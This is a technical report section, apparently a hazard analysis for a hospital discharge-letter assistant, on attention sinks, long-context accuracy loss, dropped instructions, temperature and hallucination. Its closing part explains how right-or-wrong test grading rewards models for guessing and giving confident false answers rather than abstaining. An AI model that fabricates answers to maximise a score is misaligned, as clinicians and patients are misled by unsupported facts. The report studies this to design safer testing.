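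Qiu and colleagues say that the gate eliminates the sink, while Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analyse how it weakens the sink's influence on the head's output and on training. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the main pattern in the heads' output before the gate often still followed the most attended tokens, and that the gate weakened this pattern. This does not show that a large sink remained, because they picked out the most attended tokens in each text regardless of how much attention those tokens received.

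The two accounts are compatible. A gate acts after the head has computed its attention shares, so it can prevent a sink only indirectly, by making it unnecessary so that training no longer produces one. Rizwan and colleagues' tiny models fit this explanation. After a short training run, their gates were still mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, and the first token kept 26.1 per cent of the attention. The results varied so much between training runs that Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

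Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, explains another part of the disagreement. A gate computed only from a value vector can suppress a noisy value, but it has no information about whether the head's output is useful for the current token. In Wang's 124-million-parameter models, the first token received 7.1 per cent of attention with one such gate and 6.0 per cent without a gate.

OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a different off switch, a learned sink. Each head has an extra number $b$, and the model adds $e^{b}$ to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token with score $b$ and a value vector of zero. If $b$ is 9 and all 100 real tokens score 0, the real tokens together receive about 1.2 per cent of the attention. The head can therefore put unneeded attention in the sink instead of on a word in the text. Wang found that gpt-oss-20b puts 34 to 48 per cent of its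 attention there.

| Design | How a head switches off | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | Attends to the first token | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 3 |
| Learned sink | Attends to an empty slot | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Gate | Multiplies its output by a number near zero | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, and 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 |

Fu and colleagues give this classification for all the models except Kimi K3, whose design Rizwan and colleagues describe. Customers of a closed model usually can't find out which design it uses.

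### One word, a thousand times

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, connected sinks to the trouble with repeated words. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, where a sink forms in three steps:

1. **The first attention layer marks the first token.** Heads in this layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so its vector comes out recognisably different.
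2. **A few neurons enlarge it.** They sit in an early feed-forward network, respond to the mark, and add very large numbers to the token's vector.
3. **Later layers attend to it.** The enlarged vector attracts attention from the rest of the text.

In a long run of one word, the first layer marks each copy as if it were the first token, and the neurons enlarge the copies too. Each copy attends to other tokens, but nearly all of them are the same word and have the same value vector, since position affects only queries and keys in these models. Averaging identical vectors gives that same vector, which is also what a token gets by attending only to itself. In Llama 2's middle layers, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as a normal first token.

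A theorem in the paper covers a fixed beginning followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows without limit, the model's vector for the last copy approaches the vector it would compute for a text containing only that token, because the beginning gets a shrinking share of attention. If all scores are equal, a 10-token instruction followed by 1,000 copies receives only about 1 per cent, so the last copy's vector hardly reflects the instruction to repeat the word. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues could already see the convergence in the first layer's output with 500 copies.

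To check which neurons were responsible, they set the suspected neurons' outputs to zero. The enlarged vectors shrank sharply, both for the first token and for long runs of repeated words, so the same neurons produce the normal sink and the false ones. Li and colleagues also identified one of these neurons in Llama 2 while investigating ordinary sinks.

| Model | Repetitions that produced false sinks | Neurons identified |
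|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

Removing the neurons would also remove the useful sink, so Yona and colleagues' patch leaves the first token unchanged. It reads each sink neuron's value at the second token, which is normally not a sink, and uses that value at every later position. In their examples, this stopped the model from drifting away from the repeated word. They tested for side effects on five standard benchmarks and called the changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, whose scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points, but Mistral's scores fell slightly on every benchmark, by between 0.48 and 1.11 points.

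The explanation is incomplete. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no false sinks, and Yona and colleagues do not know why. They found sink neurons in all four models, but the first layer's way of marking tokens was specific to Llama 2.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results don't show whether current models still fail. The number of repetitions rose with each Llama generation, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The theorem applies to newer models with standard softmax attention, but it doesn't specify how many repetitions make the output go wrong. Models with gates or learned sinks should be less likely to develop sink neurons, but Yona and colleagues didn't test any.

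### Trimmed memory and low precision

Sinks also affect how engineers can save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that Kimi K3 needs about 24 gibibytes of cache for a million tokens, and that standard attention in every layer would need about 107 times as much.

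Keeping only the most recent tokens saves space, but it eventually deletes the first token, and with it the off switch. In the example with 100 tokens, the 99 ordinary ones together had 1.2 per cent of the attention. Without the sink they have all of it, so a head that should produce almost no output produces one about 83 times as strong. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the researchers who first named attention sinks found that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when the first token is deleted, and that permanently keeping the first four tokens in the cache prevents this.

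Keeping those four tokens makes the text fluent again, but the other deleted tokens are still lost. If the allergies are on the first page of a long record and the cache has dropped that page, the assistant can write a fluent letter that omits them. This is arguably worse for the hospital than the collapse, because a pharmacist would notice a page of nonsense but might not notice a missing allergy.

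Extending a model's context window can also cause problems. Qiu and colleagues trained two models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then adjusted their position encoding to accept 128,000. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the standard model scored 31.7. Before the adjustment, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did little harm within the training length. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to changes in position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

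Massive activations make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Suppose a program uses 8 bits to store each entry of a vector as one of 256 evenly spaced values. If the entries range from −1,053 to 1,053, the values are about 8.3 apart, and an ordinary entry of 2 rounds to 0. If the largest entry is 94, the values are about 0.74 apart, and the 2 rounds to about 2.2. Sun and colleagues list several remedies, such as using a separate scale for each token or storing the extreme entries with more bits. Compressing the weights is also risky, because massive activations depend on a few unusually large weights. Sun and colleagues cite work in which disturbing those weights made the model's performance collapse.

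A hospital that runs an open model should therefore test the compressed version it will use, with the same cache settings. If it uses a commercial service, it can ask the supplier whether the software ever drops part of the input.

### Filler characters in a scanned form

On this evidence, an attention sink is a useful mechanism with side effects. It lets a standard softmax model suppress attention heads when their output isn't needed, and a hospital gains nothing from trying to remove it. A hazard analysis should instead list the circumstances in which the mechanism malfunctions.

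Long repetitions in the discharge assistant's input would most likely come from scanned forms. Blank fields can turn into rows of dots, dashes or underscores, and a faulty scan can fill whole pages with one character. A loss scenario for UCA-1, the draft that omits a recorded allergy, could read: "The record contains several thousand identical filler tokens, the model treats each as if it began the text, and the draft omits the allergy printed above them." Yona and colleagues did not test documents where ordinary text follows the repetition. Tokens in that later text can still attend directly to the allergy, so the failure may be rare or may not occur.

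The hospital can find out by preparing three versions of each test record:

- the original, with a known allergy;
- the same record with a run of filler inserted;
- the same record with an equal number of tokens of harmless ordinary text in that place.

If the assistant omits the allergy only in the version with filler, repetition is the likely cause. If it also omits the allergy in the version with ordinary text, the record's length is probably the cause. Runs of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens would cover most of the range in which the older models failed. The hospital should count tokens rather than characters, because many tokenizers use a single token for a long row of dots or spaces, so a thousand dots may be far fewer than a thousand tokens.

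An ordinary program can easily prevent this by shortening any run of more than, say, ten identical dots, dashes, underscores or spaces to three before calling the model. It should leave digits alone, since removing zeros could change a dose. It should also flag pages that consist almost entirely of one character, because the scanner may have failed to read an allergy on them, in which case the model never receives it.

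## Why performance falls as the input grows longer

A model's context window limits how much input the software accepts. Some developers now advertise windows of a million tokens, but a model may do a task well with 30,000 tokens of input and badly with 200,000. The usable length is the longest input with which a model still does a given task as well as the user needs. It differs between tasks, so a hospital has to measure it on its own records.

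### Advertised and usable length

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how well open models answer questions about documents. Roig's program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to write documents from it, so every correct answer was known. Some questions concerned a single document, some required combining several, and some concerned things the documents did not mention. The table gives the overall accuracy, in per cent, of seven of the 35 models.

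| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 28.6 | – |

Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and their scores fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Only Llama 3.2 1B did not get worse. It scored under 29 per cent at both lengths, and Roig attributes its small gain to noise.

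The decline can be sudden. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points up to 128,000 tokens, less than any other model that declined, and then another 26 by 200,000. Anyone who had tested it at the two shorter lengths and extended the line would have expected a score of about 80. (Qwen3 Next, which held up best, has the gated attention described in the previous section, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to credit the gates.)

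Adding documents to this test lengthens the input, but it also makes some questions harder. A question such as "how many contracts mention X?" has more items to count, however well the model handles long inputs. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 60.7 per cent on questions that combine documents, and from 92.9 to 81.7 per cent on questions about a single document. The drop on single-document questions is the better estimate of the effect of length, because those questions stay equally hard as documents are added.

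### Attention spread over more tokens

The simplest explanation for the decline is that attention shares sum to one, so each additional token takes something from the rest. Suppose that one token holds the needed information and scores $\Delta$ above all the others, which have equal scores. Among $n$ tokens, its share is

$$a=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+(n-1)}$$

With a lead of $\Delta = 8$, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 2,981, so the token gets 74.9 per cent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 2.9 per cent among 100,000 and 0.3 per cent among a million. To keep its share at 74.9 per cent, its lead must grow by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, reaching about 14.9 at a million tokens.

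This arithmetic describes one attention head with unusually uniform scores. In a real model, much of the unneeded attention goes to an attention sink, different heads respond to different features, and a head can learn to score relevant tokens above the rest by a much wider margin. A small share of attention may also be enough if the other tokens' values roughly cancel out. Dilution makes it harder to pick out one fact from a long text, but the formula alone isn't enough to predict the length at which a model will fail.

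### Competition from similar passages

The content of the extra text also matters. Under the same formula, if a second token scores 8 above the rest, it receives as much attention as 2,981 ordinary tokens, and the first token's share among 1,000 tokens drops from 74.9 to 42.8 per cent.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models on texts that contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral text, such as random words, or competing statements of the same form. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 per cent of the time. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11 and 21 per cent at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

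Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave another code for the same word. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time without such a statement and 25 to 52 per cent of the time with at least one. Statements that gave codes for other words, such as "mountain", made little difference. Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received in the heads that normally attend to it most. This measure predicted the errors far better than text length did.

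These results are less damning than they look, because even a perfect reader has to guess when a text gives two codes for the river and marks neither as correct. At 32,000 tokens, the average text contained about 50 contradictory codes. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions hurt performance and that neutral text has little effect on this simple task, but not that a model overlooks a clear answer because similar sentences surround it.

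*Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, found that distractors lower a model's accuracy more as the input grows longer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They hid a sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate in a long text and asked the models for that advice. The distractors were similar sentences that differed in one detail, such as giving advice from a college professor instead. The question still had a single correct answer, but one distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently.

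Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. This would fit the formula, since a weaker match should give the right token a smaller lead. But all 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, and nobody has explained why.

### Distances that are rare in training

A model also needs to know where tokens are. Many current models use rotary position embedding, which turns parts of each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. A pair of entries $(x,y)$ in the vector at position $p$ becomes

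$$\bigl(x\cos p\theta-y\sin p\theta,\;\; y\cos p\theta+x\sin p\theta\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle per position. The angles of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ then differ by $(m-n)\theta$, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Other pairs of entries turn at other speeds.

The slow pairs can cause errors at distances longer than any in training. Take a pair with $\theta=0.0001$ whose query and key match exactly, so that it adds an amount proportional to $\cos((m-n)\theta)$ to the score. If no training text is longer than 8,000 tokens, the angle never exceeds 0.8 radians in training and the cosine never falls below about 0.70. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, the angle is 3 radians and the cosine is −0.99, so a match that always raised the score in training now lowers it.

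Developers can slow the rotation or train further on long texts, but long texts are scarce. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) lists this scarcity as a separate cause of the decline. It suggests that a model trained mostly on short texts learns shortcuts, such as attending mainly to the beginning and the end. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because training data with few long texts also contains few long distances between tokens.

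Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's reading comprehension score fell from about 0.56 to 0.30 as texts grew from 40 to 50 per cent of its 131,072-token window. They note that a pair of dimensions with $\theta=0.0001$ completes a full turn after 62,832 tokens, close to where the drop occurred, so distant positions might look alike. But positions that coincide for one pair still differ for pairs that turn at other speeds. The experiment also tested only one model and used different questions for the longer texts, so it does not settle why performance fell.

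The position of information in a long input affects models' performance on some tasks but not others. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models do better when the relevant information is at the beginning or end than when it is in the middle, and people still often cite this as a general law. Hong and colleagues found no notable variation when they put a hidden sentence at 11 different positions. But when they asked models to copy a long run of one word with a single different word in it, the models placed the different word most accurately if it came early.

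### Does length alone do harm?

A model might find the right passage in a long text and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting unrelated text between the facts and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 per cent.

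Du and colleagues next replaced the unrelated essays with spaces, and accuracy still fell. It also fell when they put all the spaces before the facts, so that the question directly followed the facts. They then hid the filler from attention, leaving only the gap in the position numbers. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 21.1 percentage points on general knowledge and Mistral 7B lost 11.8. The researchers conclude that input length itself lowers accuracy.

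Liu repeated the hidden-filler experiment and got a similar drop on the same general-knowledge questions, but disputes the conclusion. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy to about half, while the same text did no harm when the model could see it. A jump of 32,000 positions with nothing in between never occurs in training, so the experiment may measure the model's reaction to an unnatural gap. On general knowledge, Liu compared the kinds of filler directly, using about 4,000 tokens:

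| Filler | Accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text hidden from attention | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Du and colleagues chose spaces as the least distracting filler, but here spaces lowered performance far more than any other filler. This may be because long runs of one token can produce false attention sinks, but nobody has tested that explanation.

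The experiment with ordinary essays has neither problem, and performance still fell. Mistral 7B solved 70.6 per cent of school arithmetic problems without filler and 35.5 per cent with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. Longer input may do little harm when a model only has to repeat a fact, and more when it has to reason with it. Liu accepts this possibility because the secret-code task involves no reasoning.

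Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant facts, then started again with a short prompt containing only those facts and the question. Mistral's accuracy with 26,250 tokens of essays rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The remedy depends on the model finding the facts, and it mattered less for the larger commercial models of the time. GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points with 30,000 spaces in the prompt, depending on the task.

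Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison with chat histories. They gave models either the entire history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the parts needed to answer the question, averaging about 300. All the models did much better with the short version. The full history also contains distractors and has to be searched, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. But it does match the choice a hospital faces between sending the assistant the whole record and sending only what the letter needs.

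### Many steps instead of much text

The length experiments keep the task fixed and add text around it, whereas *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) adds steps that depend on each other. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. If every step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, the agent completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $r^H$. At $r = 0.95$, it completes 66 per cent of 8-step tasks, 44 per cent of 16-step tasks and 19 per cent of 32-step tasks.

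In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent followed a hidden chain of links and could see each link only after inspecting the one before. These are the success rates of five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
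| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All nine models are old or small, and newer ones complete much longer tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the pattern of decline is more interesting. Qwen2.5 72B looked perfect at two and four steps. On long tasks, the models' average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a task to 44 per cent in the last, and they seldom recovered after making a mistake.

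Tasks with more steps usually also involve more text. To separate the two effects, Mittal ran three simpler tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date, in three ways. The model received the instructions one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history and a note of the current state, or all at once. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, with a factor of about 0.50. When the model received all the instructions at once, accuracy was lower from the start, but the factor was about 0.67, which is not clearly different from the result with the full history.

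Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that the length of the context does not. The experiment supports the claim about steps well for these tasks, but it can't rule out an effect of very long contexts, because 32 short instructions probably make a much shorter text than the 128,000 tokens at which Roig saw large losses.

Another study of agents, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that shortening their history improved accuracy. Four open models researched difficult questions with a search engine, and often gave up or offered an answer they were unsure of long before the context window was full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2 per cent of its attempts on one benchmark this way, and telling it to keep searching only lowered this to 57.8 per cent. Seven ways of summarising, deleting or dividing up the history raised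 GLM-4.7's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 51.8 per cent to between 57.5 and 60.4 per cent. Some of the gain came from the many additional searches that agents made after their history was shortened.

The two results do not conflict, because whether trimming helps or harms depends on whether the task still needs what was removed. Xia and colleagues mostly removed old web pages and records of failed searches, which the agent no longer needed and which seemed to encourage it to give up. Mittal removed earlier steps of a calculation, and every later step depended on them.

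Both kinds of decline can affect a discharge letter. Copying an allergy from a 100,000-token record takes only one step, but the record is long, so the length experiments apply. Working out today's dose from a prescription and nine later changes takes ten dependent steps, even if all the entries fit on one page.

### The newest models

Long-context scores have risen quickly in 2026. In one common test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the user makes several very similar requests during a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third. The version with eight similar requests is a fair test of competition because the right answer is always clear. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scores below come from CodingFleet, a website that compiled them from OpenAI's announcements, and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

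| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at a million tokens in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), at 76 per cent. Claims that the strongest models cannot find things in very long texts are therefore out of date, at least when the task is to reproduce a passage.

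Models still lose accuracy on other tasks as the input grows longer. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points and must find which points can be reached in a certain number of steps. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on lists of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on lists of a million. In this test too, the task itself grows with the length of the input, as Hong and colleagues point out.

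The most relevant test for a hospital uses medical records. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes the kind of reader the test is meant for, a claims professional who must work out what happened to a patient, and in what order, from a record of 150 visits. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports how the latest models do on the test's harder questions. An answer passes if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9 per cent.

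The models fail in different ways. GPT-6.2 Sol has the highest accuracy score, 98.9 per cent, so it hardly ever contradicts the record. But no model passes more than 43.9 per cent of the time, so more than half of GPT-6.2 Sol's answers must leave something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, 64.8 per cent, so even the most complete model leaves something out of more than a third of its answers, as the discharge assistant does when it omits an allergy. Only 41.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers pass, so about 23 per cent are complete but contradict the record. Artificial Analysis does not break the scores down by length, so some of these failures might also occur with short records. The questions are also broader than "list the allergies", which should be easier to answer.

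### Instructions that fade or disappear

Safety instructions are part of the input too. A system prompt might include an instruction to list every allergy, even one marked as historical. After a long session, that instruction competes for attention with tens of thousands of later tokens, some of which may conflict with it.

OpenAI describes such a failure in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. It writes that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer an ongoing task as a new goal, and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. It says Astra is better at this but gives no failure rate for Astra or the earlier models. In the hospital, a pharmacist who writes "make it shorter" could receive a shorter letter that omits the historical allergies.

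In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 to set a safe speed for a self-driving car from a list of engineering requirements, to which he had added material from unrelated fields. The model broke the same safety constraint in all 20 trials, even with a large allowance for reasoning, so more reasoning does not always prevent this failure. Zhang uses the result to promote his own framework, and 20 runs of a single problem can't establish how common the failure is.

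A constraint can also disappear from the input. When a long session fills the context window, many products replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. OpenAI writes that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier bug fix failed. It has therefore given Codex, its coding agent, notes that carry over from one context window to the next and a way to search earlier windows.

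OpenAI's examples are technical details, but a summary can drop a safety instruction just as easily if the software doesn't protect it. Repeated summaries make this more likely. If each summary kept an instruction 95 per cent of the time and a lost instruction was never restored, it would survive ten summaries only about 60 per cent of the time. Once the instruction is lost, a better model doesn't help, because it never receives the instruction.

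Ordinary software can prevent most of this in the discharge assistant. It can start a new session for each patient and add the standing instructions to every request, separate from any text the model summarises. If a pharmacist gives an instruction that should apply to all letters, someone has to add it to the system prompt, because an instruction typed into one session doesn't carry over to the next.

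### Testing by length band

For UCA-1, the draft that omits a recorded allergy, "the record is long" is too vague a triggering condition. The studies above suggest more precise ones:

- The allergy appears once, in an old note, and tens of thousands of tokens separate it from the request.
- Other entries resemble it, such as a relative's allergy or a side effect that isn't an allergy.
- Entries contradict each other. A form says "no known drug allergies", and a later note describes a reaction to penicillin.
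- The record describes the allergy in other words, for example as a rash after Augmentin, a brand that contains a penicillin.
- The current treatment follows from a long series of changes.
- The software has shortened or summarised part of the record or the conversation.

An average over all records can hide the effect of length. Suppose 5 per cent of the hospital's records exceed 128,000 tokens, and the assistant omits an allergy in 10 per cent of those but in 0.2 per cent of the others. The overall rate is then about 0.7 per cent. A random sample of 300 records would include about 15 long ones, and the assistant would have a one-in-five chance of handling all 15 correctly.

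The hospital should therefore test each length band separately, for example up to 8,000 tokens, 8,000 to 32,000, 32,000 to 128,000, and above that. It can start with 300 short records, each with a known allergy, and add notes to make a version of each record for every longer band. That makes 1,200 letters, with the same patients and allergies in every band. The allergy should appear near the beginning in a third of the records, near the middle in another third, and near the end in the rest.

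Half of the added notes should be neutral, such as physiotherapy reports that mention no medicines. The other half should contain the similar and contradictory entries listed above, with dates or sources that make the correct answer clear. Without those dates or sources, the test would penalise the assistant for failing to guess, which was the flaw in the secret-code experiment. If omissions increase with neutral notes, length is the likely cause, and the hospital can shorten the input. If they increase only with competing notes, shortening won't help much unless it removes those notes, and somebody may need to correct the record.

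The longest band that meets the hospital's standard becomes the assistant's limit, even if the developer advertises a longer context window. For longer records, the program can use the remedy that Du and colleagues tried. The program divides the record into parts that fit within the limit, has the model copy out every mention of an allergy from each part, and gives the copied passages to the model that writes the letter. This method needs its own 300 test records, because any allergy that the model misses while copying will be missing from the letter.

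## Invented facts and answers that vary between runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program around it picks a token. The discharge assistant can therefore write two different letters from the same record, and either may contain a fact that isn't in the record.

### Temperature

Temperature, $T$, is a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program divides each token's score $x_i$ by the temperature before applying softmax:

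$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Suppose the draft has reached "Allergies:" and only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "penicillin" (score 2) | "none" (score 1) | "latex" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, about one letter in four would list no allergies. The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score. This makes the output more consistent but not more accurate, because if "none" had the highest score, the program would pick it every time.

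### Why pretraining leads to fabrication

Fabrication means producing a fluent false statement with no basis in the input or in fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, generating true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The two error rates are then related by

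$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the model's error rate on the test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements.

The proof has two cases. If the model accepts a tenth of the false statements, each accepted statement has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates false statements at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the true statements, it must put about a tenth of its probability on statements to which it assigns low probability, and most of those are false. The factor of 2 appears because each type of statement makes up half the test.

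The second half of the proof requires the model to be calibrated. The calibration error $\delta$ is the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model generates them. Pretraining keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Judging is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Suppose that 20 of every 100 birthdays in the training text belong to people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 per cent of further birthdays from the same source would belong to people whose birthday the model has never seen. It can only guess these. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

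$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that occur once, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With $s=0.20$, $\delta=0$ and 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 18 per cent. With a million examples it is only about 8 per cent, so the theorem is informative mainly for very large collections.

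The training text in this argument contains no errors. Models also repeat some of the errors in real text. But the result covers only calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never fabricate anything.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

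Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. If its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing adds, on average, 12 correct answers and 28 false ones.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 |
| −1 | 44 | 60 |
| −3 | −12 | 60 |
| −9 | −180 | 60 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess can gain a point and can't lose one, so abstaining never pays. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with the threshold $t$ stated in the question. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

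$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 in the table correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want this rule in the main tests, because a model that does well on a separate fabrication test would still lose points everywhere else.

In reply, *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, defines truth only by the training source. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version mostly avoids this problem by allowing any set of outputs to count as errors, though it still assumes error-free training text.

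The argument about grading proves what a model should do to maximise its score, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both grading rules and compare the results. The paper therefore doesn't show how much of today's fabrication would disappear if the tests changed. Developers also train models on many things besides these tests.

In a discharge letter, the incentive to guess matters more than the theorem about rare facts, because most of what belongs in the letter is in the record. If the record names a drug but gives no dose, a model that has learned to fill gaps may supply the usual dose. Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

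A general fabrication rate would be of limited use to the hospital. With the same knowledge, the model in the table gives false answers to 28 per cent of the questions if it doesn't abstain and to none if it does. The medical-record test in the previous section comes closest to measuring a fabrication rate for current models, but an answer can also contradict the record because the model misread it. The test also doesn't measure how often a model fills in a blank, and long records probably make fabrication more common.

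Repeating a question can expose a guess, as it did when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays, but it doesn't supply the right answer. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six methods for making a model's output more reliable. In it, voting among answers and self-correction held back doubtful records but did not make the results more accurate. The article recommends replacing generation with an ordinary lookup where possible. The hospital could do this for doses and allergies that its database stores in separate fields.

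### Different answers at temperature zero

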